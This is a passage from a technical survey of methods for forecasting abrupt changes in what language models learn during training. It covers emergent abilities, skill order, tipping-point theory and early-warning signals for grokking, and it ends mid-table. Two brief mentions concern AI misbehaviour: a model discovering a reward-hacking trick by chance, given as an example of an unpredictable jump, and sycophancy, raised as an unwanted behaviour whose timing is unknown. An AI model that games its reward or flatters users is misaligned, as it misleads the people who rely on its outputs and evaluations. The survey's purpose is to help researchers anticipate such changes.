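| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 lowers the loss on these tokens by 0.47, but the score only reaches 11%. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the loss by just 0.17, but the score climbs to 60%. Someone who watched only the score would see most of the gain arrive suddenly, during the smaller improvement in loss.

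In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden abilities are artifacts of the metrics used to measure them. They compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one run. On arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models jumped as the models got larger when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly under a metric that gave partial credit for nearly correct ones.

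If this explanation holds for a particular ability, forecasters can predict when it will appear. Suppose the error rate per token is now 0.20 and has been halving every 10,000 steps. If that trend continues, the error rate will fall to 0.05 in 20,000 steps, and the score will rise from 11% to 60%. This rise would be hard to predict from earlier scores alone.

But some changes are abrupt even under smooth metrics. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, the probability of a single correct token jumped. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such jumps are common even when the overall loss falls smoothly.

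The metric can therefore explain some jumps but not all. To check whether it explains a given jump, a forecaster can plot the log-probability of the correct answer at each checkpoint. If the log-probability rises steadily, extrapolation may work. If it also jumps, the forecaster needs an earlier signal from inside the model, and whether one exists depends on what causes the change.

### The order in which skills appear

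The order in which a model learns skills may be easier to predict than the exact training steps at which it learns them. Liu and colleagues propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that language models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining and learn simple skills before combinations of those skills.

Researchers tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and a composite one to turn it into "RUNNING". They dated each skill to the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%. Copying came early in all the models, followed by simple changes to words, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks.

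Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The orders were similar even for models trained on quite different data, such as one that saw mostly ordinary text and one that saw a lot of code. Some of this similarity may come from tasks that neither model in a pair learned, because Liu and colleagues placed all unlearned tasks together at the end of the order.

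The result also depends on how one defines when a skill appears. When Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached a given share of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach that share early without really being able to do the task, because its best accuracy is low. A fixed accuracy threshold is also more practical for forecasting, since a model's best accuracy is unknown until training ends.

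The order of simple and composite skills was less regular. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three cases before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter, so this simple task may have been harder for the models than its designers assumed.

Liu and colleagues then predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training without testing the model on that task at each checkpoint. They represented each task by a function vector, which summarizes the model's internal activity when it performs the task correctly. They estimated accuracy on the untested task from accuracy on the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

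These R² values are squared correlations, so they can be high when a prediction has the right shape but the wrong level. For the largest model, a version that used only simple tasks had an R² of 0.86, but its predictions were off by an average of 24 percentage points. With all other tasks included, the average error was about 10 points.

The method also doesn't forecast accuracy at later steps, because estimating a task's accuracy at step 50,000 requires the scores on other tasks at step 50,000. The function vector requires prompts that the model answers correctly, so the method can't predict a skill before the model first shows it. It can still save a developer some testing.

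The developer could use the stable order to forecast a new model's skills by taking the order from an earlier model. If the earlier model learned to translate soon after it learned to form plurals, the developer could start testing the new model for translation more often once it can form plurals. The developer could predict which skills to expect next but not when, because the models reached the same skills after very different amounts of training. The tasks all measure useful skills, so it is also unknown whether unwanted behaviors such as sycophancy have a stable place in the order.

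## Why some abrupt changes give warning and others do not

Ecologists and climate scientists have long tried to predict abrupt changes, such as the collapse of a fish stock, from earlier measurements. Their best-known method is to look for signs that a system is taking longer to recover from small disturbances. It works for only some causes of abrupt change, so anyone applying it to model training needs to know which causes operate there.

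### Critical slowing down

Suppose x is a system's distance from its resting state, and

dx/dt = −kx + noise

The term −kx is a restoring force of strength k that pulls x back toward zero, while the noise keeps pushing it away. After a single push, x shrinks as e^(−kt), so it falls to 37% of its initial size after the recovery time, 1/k. The noise adds variance at a constant rate σ², and the restoring force removes it at a rate of 2k times the current variance, so the two balance when the variance is σ²/(2k). Measurements one time unit apart have a correlation of e^(−k), because that fraction of the first deviation remains at the second measurement.

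If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the recovery time rises from 1 to 10, the variance rises tenfold, and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. This is called critical slowing down. In DMD, it appears as the eigenvalue e^(−k) approaching 1 from inside the unit circle.

A standard example shows why k might fall. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) uses the equation dx/dt = u + x², where u represents outside conditions and slowly rises toward zero. While u is negative, the system has a stable resting state at −√(−u) and an unstable state at +√(−u). Near the resting state, k equals 2√(−u), so k falls toward zero as u rises. When u reaches zero, the two states merge and disappear, and x grows without limit. A point where a stable state disappears or loses its stability is called a bifurcation.

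The warning in this example comes late. If u starts at −0.25, where k is 1, the variance has risen by only 41% when u is halfway to the bifurcation. It reaches ten times its starting value only when u has covered 99% of the distance.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea to the physics of magnets. It appeals to ecologists because they can calculate variance and correlation from a record of one quantity, without knowing the system's equations. Early warning is also valuable because such changes can be hard to undo. A lake that turns murky as nutrients build up may not clear until nutrients fall far below the level at which it changed. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* makes a similar case in climate science, where a warning would give societies time to adapt.

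Researchers usually calculate both signs over a moving window of at least 30 to 50 measurements and look for a rising trend, but the trend does not show when the change will happen. Masuda fitted a curve to the rising variance and detected an approaching bifurcation in all 100 simulations of a system with two stable states. The true bifurcation was at about u = 3.08. In about a tenth of the runs, the method detected it before u = 2.4 and predicted a point well below the true one.

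### Random jumps and conditions that change too fast

A system can also leave its resting state while the restoring force is still strong. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by a bifurcation from tipping caused by noise or by how fast conditions change.

Suppose u stays at −0.25 in Masuda's equation, so that the resting state stays at −0.5, the unstable state at 0.5, and k at 1. If a rare series of pushes carries x past 0.5, x keeps growing. Neither the variance nor the correlation shows a trend beforehand, because nothing about the system has changed. A forecaster can estimate only the probability of a jump. If the average wait is 10,000 steps, the chance of a jump in the next 1,000 is about 10%, however many steps have already passed without one.

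For the third kind, Ashwin and colleagues use the equation dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where λ increases at a constant rate r, which moves the resting state. The restoring force is 2√μ at every fixed λ, so it never weakens. But x lags behind the moving state, and if r exceeds μ, it falls too far behind to recover. With μ = 1, x can keep up at r = 0.9 but not at r = 1.1.

Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect slowing-down methods to work when noise or speed causes the change, because neither requires a loss of stability. But they expect similar methods to work for some speed-induced changes, including this one. Measured relative to the moving state, the restoring force is 2√(μ − r), which vanishes as r approaches μ. If r increased gradually, x would therefore slow down before it ran away, but a jump in r from 0.5 to 1.1 would give no such warning.

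### How the signs have performed on data

The signs can also appear when no abrupt change is coming. Stronger noise raises the variance σ²/2k even if k stays the same, and Masuda shows that steadily strengthening noise can produce an almost perfect upward trend. The correlation e^(−k) does not depend on the strength of the noise, so it provides a check, but not always a reliable one. In the experiments of *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system*, variance gave warning of the transition, but the correlation fell as the critical point approached and rose only when the experimenters added noise with a loudspeaker.

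Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the past*, examined twelve past transitions, including losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, the ends of two ice ages, and changes in building activity in Pueblo societies. Variance rose before nine of them and correlation before seven. An indicator equally likely to rise or fall would have risen before six on average. A classifier trained on data derived from earlier transitions in the same systems gave a rising probability of a transition before all twelve.

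The results were worse for lakes. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested several methods on plankton records from nine lakes. With yearly data, the classical moving-window method applied to single species groups was right 29% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method was right 71% of the time, but its 95% interval ran from 47% to 87%. The results were poor partly because many of the abrupt shifts were probably not bifurcations. The researchers found evidence of bifurcations in only four lakes, and in each of these it appeared in either the plant or the animal plankton but not both.

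In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) analyzed an ice-core record of the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, a series of rapid warmings during the last ice age. They ruled out a bifurcation and concluded that random fluctuations probably caused the events, which would make them very hard to predict.

Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the cause is known. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch et al., 2026) measured how often rising variance ranked a system that was about to tip above one that was not, where chance is 50%. Variance ranked them correctly more than 91% of the time in two models with bifurcations but only 50% to 64% of the time in six others, so even a bifurcation doesn't guarantee a usable signal in a short, noisy record. In four models where conditions changed too fast, variance ranked them correctly only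 27% to 48% of the time.

Waiting for more data is also risky. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* calculates how long a record must be to show a change in each warning sign. At the point where 50 years of data are enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in correlation takes about 75 years. Closer to the bifurcation, the average wait for a random jump becomes shorter than the 50-year window, so the system may tip before enough data has been collected.

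### A plateau whose end is predictable

Other abrupt changes in training occur because the network starts close to an unstable state and moves away from it, at first too slowly to affect the loss. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves an example that shows how this happens.

The network has two layers with one weight each and simply multiplies its input by both weights. Its task is to multiply the input by a target s. If both weights have the same value w, the loss is (s − w²)²/2, and with a very small learning rate, gradient descent follows

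dw/dt = w(s − w²)

The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so when both are small, both learn slowly. The product a = w² determines what the network does. Its rate of change is 2w · dw/dt, which gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where a₀ is the starting value. With s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a reaches half the target at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. The last column of the table shows a forecast that uses only the values of a at t = 0 and t = 1 and assumes that a keeps growing by the same factor.

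| Time | Loss | a | Natural log of a | Forecast of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.001 | −6.91 | – |
| 1 | 0.493 | 0.007 | −4.91 | – |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.052 | −2.96 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.288 | −1.25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.749 | −0.29 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.957 | −0.04 | 21 |

By t = 1, a has grown sevenfold but the loss has fallen by just over 1%, so someone who saw only the loss could easily conclude that the network was not learning. The logarithm of a rises by almost exactly 2 per unit of time until about t = 2. The forecast puts the halfway point at t = 3.12, which is somewhat too early, but it gives well over two time units of warning.

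The forecast fails after the jump. It is a linear model, in which a grows by a constant factor, so it can't represent growth slowing near the target. At t = 5 it predicts 21, while the true value is 0.957. The early data can't correct this, because a system that followed da/dt = 2a(1 − a/5) would start almost identically but level off at 5.

Additional knowledge can supply the missing limit. Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, trained models only on data from before a tipping point, ran them forward, and predicted tipping at the time when the models' output began to violate a known physical law. In a simulation of cloud cover, this method predicted the tipping date to within 10 days, almost two and a half years ahead. In the linear network, a forecaster could use the loss in place of the physical law.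 The loss computed at the extrapolated weights would stop falling when the forecast of *a* reaches 1, at t = 3.47. Since gradient descent with a small learning rate doesn't raise the loss, growth must slow down by then. This calculation is easy when the weights move along a single direction, but in a large network the other weights would change in the meantime.

The plateau lasts longer when a starts smaller or when the pattern in the data is weaker (smaller s). Starting a at one millionth instead of one thousandth moves the halfway point from t = 3.45 to t = 6.9, although the initial losses are nearly the same. Saxe and colleagues show that, under suitable starting conditions, a network with many weights learns each independent pattern along its own S-shaped curve, in a time roughly proportional to 1/s. A second pattern with s = 0.5, also starting at one thousandth, would reach half its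 target at t = 6.2, so the loss would fall in two steps. In their simulations, a nonlinear network followed similar curves, though they caution that this probably depends on the task.

Not every network has such a plateau. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) contrasts these curves with those of a single-layer network, which approaches its target quickly at first and then ever more slowly. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that two-layer linear networks can follow either kind of curve, depending on how much the two layers' initial weights differ in size.

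### Hidden progress

The growth of *a* during the plateau is an example of hidden progress, in which training steadily changes something inside the network while the loss and accuracy barely move. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied hidden progress in networks that can't be solved so simply, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

In one set of experiments, networks received a string of random bits and had to predict whether the number of ones among a few of them was odd or even, without being told which bits mattered. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Identifying only two of the relevant bits does not improve accuracy, because the answer still depends on the third. In most networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

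Barak and colleagues found that the starting weights largely determined when the jump happened. Runs that started from the same weights jumped at similar times even when they trained on different batches. This timing is part of their strong evidence that training does not find the right bits by random search, which would make the jump unpredictable, like one caused by noise. A random search would also sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of their million runs did.

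They explain the jump by a small difference in the initial gradient between the relevant bits and the others. Training gradually amplifies this difference until it affects the answers. To make the progress visible, they measured the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on noise, which contained nothing to learn.

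A forecaster can use this measurement without knowing which bits matter. But each of these networks had only one thing to learn. A language model learns many things at once, and its weights move throughout training, so a forecaster could not tell from the size of the movement which ability was about to appear.

### Which kind of change training resembles

Training is an open system in the sense of Ashwin and colleagues, meaning that outside inputs affect its course. Randomly chosen batches add noise, and the developer sets the learning rate and the data. Both the noise and the developer's choices complicate the classical warning signs.

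Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. This factor is also the correlation between successive steps. Suppose h is 1 and the developer lowers η from 0.1 to 0.05. The correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and recovery takes twice as many steps. The minimum is as stable as before, but the change looks like critical slowing down. The variance falls by about half, because smaller steps also add less noise. A forecaster has to subtract the effects of the learning-rate schedule before interpreting correlation or variance as a warning sign.

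If the learning rate instead rises toward the stability limit of 2/h, the variance grows as theory predicts, but the correlation approaches −1 because each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side. Someone waiting for the correlation to rise would miss this warning. Ma and colleagues make the same point about rapidly oscillating systems and cite heart cells whose correlation fell before a change of rhythm.

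Checkpoints are also usually too far apart to show a change in correlation. If a deviation shrinks by 1% per step, only about 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps, the usual gap between Pythia checkpoints. The forecaster would need a quantity recorded every few steps, such as the loss.

Abrupt changes in training are probably of several kinds. The linear network and the bit-counting task suggest that some abilities grow from a small beginning, so they can be predicted if one finds the right quantity to measure. A rare reward-hacking trick that a model discovers by chance is closer to a random jump. A sudden switch to new fine-tuning data is more like a change in conditions that the system can't keep up with, and earlier checkpoints may show no sign of its effects.

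For changes of this last kind, a developer has an advantage over an ecologist because the developer knows the schedule in advance. Sevinchan and colleagues' results suggest that such knowledge helps. When they gave their forecasting model two example runs for comparison, it ranked the speed-induced cases correctly 67% to 91% of the time. They note that some of the model's inputs contained indirect information about the changing conditions, which the variance method did not have.

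The spread of arrival times between seeds in the Pythia models doesn't show which kind of change occurred, because the seed determines both the initial weights and the batches. To separate their effects, a researcher could take a checkpoint from the plateau, continue training several copies of it on different batches, and record when each copy acquires the ability. If the times are close together, the checkpoint already contains most of what determines the timing, and it makes sense to look for a precursor. If they are spread out like the waiting times of a random event, even a perfect measurement of that checkpoint could give only the probability that the ability will appear by a given time.

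## Signals that precede grokking

Grokking became the usual test bed for early warnings because it is easy to produce and recognize. The networks also take little compute to train, so researchers can study hundreds of runs. The training loss is close to zero for most of the delay between memorization and generalization, so any warning has to come from another measurement.

Negative runs, in which the network never groks, are harder to obtain because a network that hasn't grokked may need more time. Many researchers produce them by switching off weight decay, which usually prevents grokking. A signal that separates these runs from the ones that grok may then reflect the difference in weight decay rather than the approach of grokking.

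### Oscillations in the early loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues looked for a low-compute way to find settings that lead to grokking. They trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on addition modulo 97. In one run, the network memorized its training data within 300 steps but generalized only at about step 7,000. They noticed that the learning curves of networks that grok tend to oscillate, and asked whether the oscillations appear early enough to predict grokking.

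Their signal uses only the training loss over the first 400 steps. They remove the slow trend, apply a Fourier transform, which splits the curve into oscillations of different frequencies, and add up the energy at all frequencies:

E = ∫ |F(ω)|² dω

F(ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency ω. E is the variance of the loss around its trend, up to a constant factor. For example, a loss that alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the trend has a variance of 0.01.

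Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues calculated E for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and compared it with validation accuracy at step 10,000. Maps of the two quantities look similar. If the similarity is reliable, a researcher could identify promising settings with 4% of the compute. The signal indicates whether a network will generalize within 10,000 steps, but not at which step.

Comparing the maps by eye gives no false-alarm rate. Each point has different settings, and the learning rate affects both the oscillations and the outcome. Large learning rates increased the oscillations without directly leading to grokking. As with critical slowing down, stronger noise alone can raise the variance.

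### Curvature and the order of training steps

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, Xu takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, which leads to the weights θ_AB. Taking the steps in the opposite order leads to θ_BA. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the two end points would coincide. The commutator defect is the distance between them, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

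D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ ‖η g_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point and η is the size of the test steps. Xu repeats the measurement with five pairs of batches and takes the median. The alarm sounds when this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training. Each check costs about as much as 20 training steps.

The measure builds on Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, in which a single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in the weights' path. The difference between θ_AB and θ_BA was almost perpendicular to the path's main directions. Random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so Xu compared the result with random subspaces. The part of the difference that lay along the main directions was small, but about two to three times what chance would produce. Xu interprets this to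 mean that the network moves along a narrow path while curvature builds up on either side, until it escapes to a solution that generalizes.

Xu tested the alarm on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of parentheses and predicts how many are open at each position. A network counted as grokked once its test accuracy stayed at 98% or above for three evaluations. Among the runs that grokked, the alarm sounded beforehand in 11 of 12 on SCAN and all 15 on Dyck, with leads of 200 to 112,000 steps.

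The longest lead times occur because the alarm sounds near the start of training, and its timing is a weak guide to when grokking will happen. In three Dyck runs that differed only in their seed, the alarm sounded at step 200 each time, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, it sounded at step 1,500 both times, but the networks grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

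Xu fits a power law to the SCAN leads:

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

The fit has an R² of 0.99, but this is weak evidence that the timing is predictable. When the alarm comes early, the lead and the grokking step are nearly equal, so we should expect a close fit. The formula also requires the grokking step, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

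The leads also depend on how Xu defines grokking. In a second analysis of the three Dyck seeds, Xu defined it as the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%. This shortened the leads from 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps to 400, 1,200 and 800.

Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked, and the alarm may still have been triggered in some of them. In Xu's earlier controls on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold, which suggests that a rule based on a tenfold rise could give many false alarms.

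The formula's scaling may cause some of this growth. For small steps, the distance between the end points is proportional to the curvature times one gradient, but the formula divides it by the product of two gradients. Suppose a network has one weight, the loss has curvature 1 on batch A and 2 on batch B, and both gradients are 0.1. The defect is then 10, and it rises to 100 if both gradients fall to 0.01 while the curvatures stay the same. Gradients become small whenever a network memorizes its training data, whether or not it later generalizes.

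Xu also intervened in training to test whether the curvature helps cause grokking. On the Dyck task, a single push in the direction that increases the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push prevented grokking within the available steps, but repeated small doses of noise accelerated it. Neither intervention had any effect on modular arithmetic. Removing the part of each gradient outside the main directions of travel delayed grokking on SCAN and Dyck and prevented it on modular arithmetic.

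Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking. However, removing part of the gradient also stops the network from learning anything that requires movement in the removed directions. The delay therefore doesn't show that curvature itself is necessary, or that the defect is a reliable early sign of grokking.

### Separation of classes inside the network

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures the network's internal representations instead of its loss. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) uses the values in the second-to-last layer for examples the network has not trained on. Golwala groups these examples by their correct answer and finds the center of each group:

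ILDR = (mean squared distance between centers) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own center)

If the centers are 2 units apart and each example is 1 unit from its center, ILDR is 4. If each example then moves to 0.5 units from its center, ILDR rises to 16. The alarm triggers when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR alarm went off 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps. An alarm based on a fall in the overall size (norm) of the weights went off after grokking in every run. The ILDR alarm's lead was usually longer when grokking was more delayed. It was 2,900 steps on division and 14,800 steps in a single run on combining permutations, which grokked at step 20,200.

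The alarm's lead over grokking disappeared when the network had more training data. The lead was 3,400 steps with 20% of all examples used for training. With 40%, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50%, it came at the same time. Golwala attributes this to representations and accuracy improving almost simultaneously when data are plentiful. The alarm rule also contributes, because the network with 40% of the data grokked at step 3,000, when Golwala measured the baseline, so no alarm defined relative to that baseline could have come before grokking.

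ILDR requires labeled test examples, which can also be used to measure test accuracy directly. In a separate experiment with five seeds, Golwala measured test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm and found 32% to 37% in three runs, 99% in another and 7% in the last. Guessing would give about 1%. The alarm may therefore often sound when accuracy is already rising. Golwala compared ILDR only with signals from the weights and gradients. Showing that it provides additional warning would require comparing it with an alarm based on test accuracy or test loss.

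None of the main experiments included networks that never grok. In the closest case, Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold when the alarm sounded, and two of three networks then failed to grok within 20,000 steps. The alarm had detected that these networks were on course to grok, but the lower learning rate changed the outcome.

### Spectral Edge Dynamics

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) proposes a more general theory that abrupt changes in learning happen when the main directions of the weight updates separate or change places. The method keeps a rolling window of the latest W updates, usually about ten. In the grokking experiments, each update is the change between successive checkpoints in the weights that control attention. The updates form the rows of a matrix X, with one column per weight.

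Computing with X directly is expensive because it has so many columns, so Xu uses its Gram matrix:

G = XXᵀ

G has only W rows and columns. Each entry is the dot product of two updates, so the diagonal entries are the updates' squared lengths and the others reflect how well different updates align. The eigenvalues of G are the squares of X's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_W, which measure how much the weights moved along each main direction.

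Suppose the window contains two updates of length 1. If they are perpendicular, both singular values are 1, and neither direction dominates. If their dot product is 0.8, the eigenvalues of G are 1.8 and 0.2. The singular values are then 1.34 and 0.45, so the first is three times the second.

With more updates, Xu calculates the ratio of each singular value to the next and looks for the largest:

k* = the position k at which σₖ/σₖ₊₁ is largest

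The first k* directions are dominant and the rest are weaker. The gap is the difference between the singular values on either side of this boundary. As training continues, the window moves forward, and the gap can grow, shrink or move to another position.

The gap limits how fast the dominant directions can rotate. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the sine of the rotation angle is at most the change in G divided by the difference between the two eigenvalues at the boundary. If G changes by 0.1 and the eigenvalues differ by 1, the rotation is at most about 6 degrees. If they differ by only 0.1, the bound rises to 90 degrees, and a dominant direction can change places with a weaker one.

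In Xu's theory, learning along a direction stalls when its gap closes, because the direction then changes from one window to the next. When a gap opens, a new direction becomes stable, and the network can make steady progress along it. Test performance improves only if moving in this direction lowers the test loss as well as the training loss. On this account, the direction that leads to generalization is present during memorization but is mixed with others of similar strength, and the network groks after that direction separates from them.

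Xu also derives an equation for how the gap changes. Differences in curvature and gradient strength between neighboring directions can widen or narrow it, while damping from average curvature and weight decay shrinks it. With damping alone, large gaps would tend to shrink, so the gap would correlate negatively with its rate of change. In GPT-2 (124 million weights), the correlation was +0.08. Xu considers this inconclusive because the differences between directions may outweigh the damping.

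### Whether the gap detects grokking or weight decay

Xu reports that changes in the gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 runs without it. The tasks were Dyck, SCAN and several kinds of modular arithmetic. The most consistent change was a decline in σ₂² − σ₃², the difference between the second and third eigenvalues of G. By the time of grokking, this difference had fallen by an average factor of 33 on Dyck, 43 on SCAN and 40 on modular arithmetic with a single operation.

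However, the figures of 24 and one are counts of the networks that grokked. A forecaster who knew only whether weight decay was on would have predicted the outcome correctly in 47 of the 48 runs. The contrast between the groups therefore doesn't show that the gap predicts grokking. Redman and colleagues' comparison of Koopman spectra had the same problem.

Weight decay may also change the gap directly. On the arithmetic tasks, the largest ratio between neighboring singular values early in training averaged 1.40 with weight decay and 2.58 without it. An early measurement could therefore separate the groups well because it reflects whether weight decay was used, which the developer already knows.

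One run gives some evidence that the gap tracks grokking. Of 12 controls on single arithmetic operations, Xu found the decline only in a network trained on x² + y² without weight decay, which grokked late. But the gap also declined in the Dyck and SCAN controls, which never grokked. Xu describes that decline as gradual, whereas the decline in the grokking runs was concentrated around the transition. An alarm would need a rule for distinguishing the two kinds of decline before grokking happens, and Xu doesn't give one.

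Without such a rule, the gap has no measured lead time. Xu compares the gap early in training with the gap at the grokking step. This shows that the gap fell in between, but not whether an observer could have recognized the fall before grokking. On Dyck, the networks grokked after so few checkpoints that Xu could fit only three updates into each window.

The choice of matrix also affects when the signal appears. In the weight matrices for Dyck and SCAN, the ratio of the first two singular values was still below 1.2 at grokking. On Dyck, it later grew into the thousands as weight decay continued to shrink the weaker directions. A forecaster watching those matrices for a large gap would have seen it only after grokking.

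### Eigenvalues that detach from a random bulk

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi et al., 2026) describes a different spectral change, in the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, where W is now a weight matrix and not the length of a window. Before training, W is random, and the eigenvalues of WWᵀ fill a continuous band called the bulk. Training adds a pattern learned from the data to W. Once the pattern is strong enough compared with the remaining randomness, an eigenvalue detaches from the bulk, and its eigenvector begins to align with the pattern. This is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition.

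They calculate when it happens in a linear network that learns to imitate a fixed matrix with a single pattern. For a learning rate ε below 1, the eigenvalue detaches at step

t = −ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ) / ln(1 − ε)

where σ sets the size of the random initial weights and r is the number of rows in W divided by the number of columns. With r = 0.5, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this happens after about 61 steps. By then, the loss has already fallen by about 70%, so in this example detachment would not give an early warning of learning.

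Park and colleagues mainly ask which learning rates and initial weights allow a network to learn at all. They also trained networks from different seeds to estimate people's ages from photographs, then compared the leading directions in the first layer. The networks developed similar directions when the settings were good, but with poor settings the directions either stayed random or reflected general variation in the images instead of features useful for estimating age. This comparison requires several runs but no test data. They did not apply it to grokking.

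The two theories disagree about what must happen before a model can learn a pattern. Park and colleagues hold that the pattern must first emerge from randomness. Xu argues that the directions in a window of updates are already far above the noise, so the important change is that these signals separate from one another. In this view, the direction that leads to generalization is detectable well before grokking. If it first had to emerge from the noise, a forecaster looking at eigenvalues could not detect it until then.

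The theories don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different matrices. Park and colleagues study weight matrices that have comparable numbers of rows and columns and get their randomness from the initial weights. Xu's matrices have about ten rows and up to hundreds of millions of columns, and their randomness comes from the choice of batches. Xu accepts that the BBP threshold can matter for much smaller matrices. The paper on the commutator defect says the threshold matters in the Dyck and SCAN experiments, so the claim that noise is negligible doesn't cover those grokking runs.

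Even for large models, the claim depends on how much noise the updates contain. Random noise of size ν in each weight produces singular values of about ν√p, where p is the number of weights. With 160 million weights and ν = 0.001, the learning rate in Xu's example, this is about 12.6, close to the smallest singular values Xu observed, which were about 12. Xu assumes a much lower noise level, and measuring the actual noise would show whether the weakest directions are signals.

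### Howe's grokking experiments

Howe tested grokking forecasts more strictly, using 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. In some runs, he changed the time of grokking by up to a factor of about 100, either by holding the norm of the weights fixed or by encouraging the network to form certain representations. He chose alarm thresholds on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of negative runs, and measured lead times on a separate set.

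Forecasts worked well when the new runs resembled the old ones. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. A further test on new runs, with predictions registered in advance, gave a median lead of 18,000 steps.

The same approach failed when Howe trained the forecaster only on normal runs and tested it on runs with interventions. An alarm based on the weight norm had a median lead of zero, because the interventions held the norm at values where normal networks never generalize. The combined forecaster also failed, because it used measurements such as the norm to rule out false alarms, and the interventions changed how those measurements related to generalization.

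A simpler probe of what the network's representations contained still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms on networks that only looked as if they would grok. Howe improved it by requiring the norm to be in a range where grokking was possible. He took this range from earlier experiments on the causes of grokking instead of fitting it to the new runs. The resulting alarm had a median lead of 12,400 steps under the same interventions and missed no grokking events.

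This worked only because he already understood part of the mechanism. Thresholds fitted to modular arithmetic did not work on handwritten digits, or vice versa. On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could stay within the 5% limit on false alarms. That set included networks that had formed the right internal structure but could not generalize, and these networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking.

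Howe also tested a spectral probe that needed no labels. It initially gave a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in his grokking experiments, and passed a first validation. In a later test with criteria set in advance, it gave false alarms on new negative runs. Howe examined individual runs and found that the probe had mostly detected whether he had intervened, not whether grokking was approaching. His interventions changed both the signal and the timing of grokking, which made the two seem related.

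### How the signals compare

The lead times below are not directly comparable because the researchers used different tasks and definitions of grokking. "Training labels" means the signal requires only the answers already used in training.

| Signal | Quantity | Lead | Negative runs | Labels needed | Tested beyond toy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early oscillations (Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues) | Variance of the training loss in the first 400 steps | Thousands of steps, but no predicted date | Runs that had not generalized by step 10,000; no false-alarm rate | Training labels | No |
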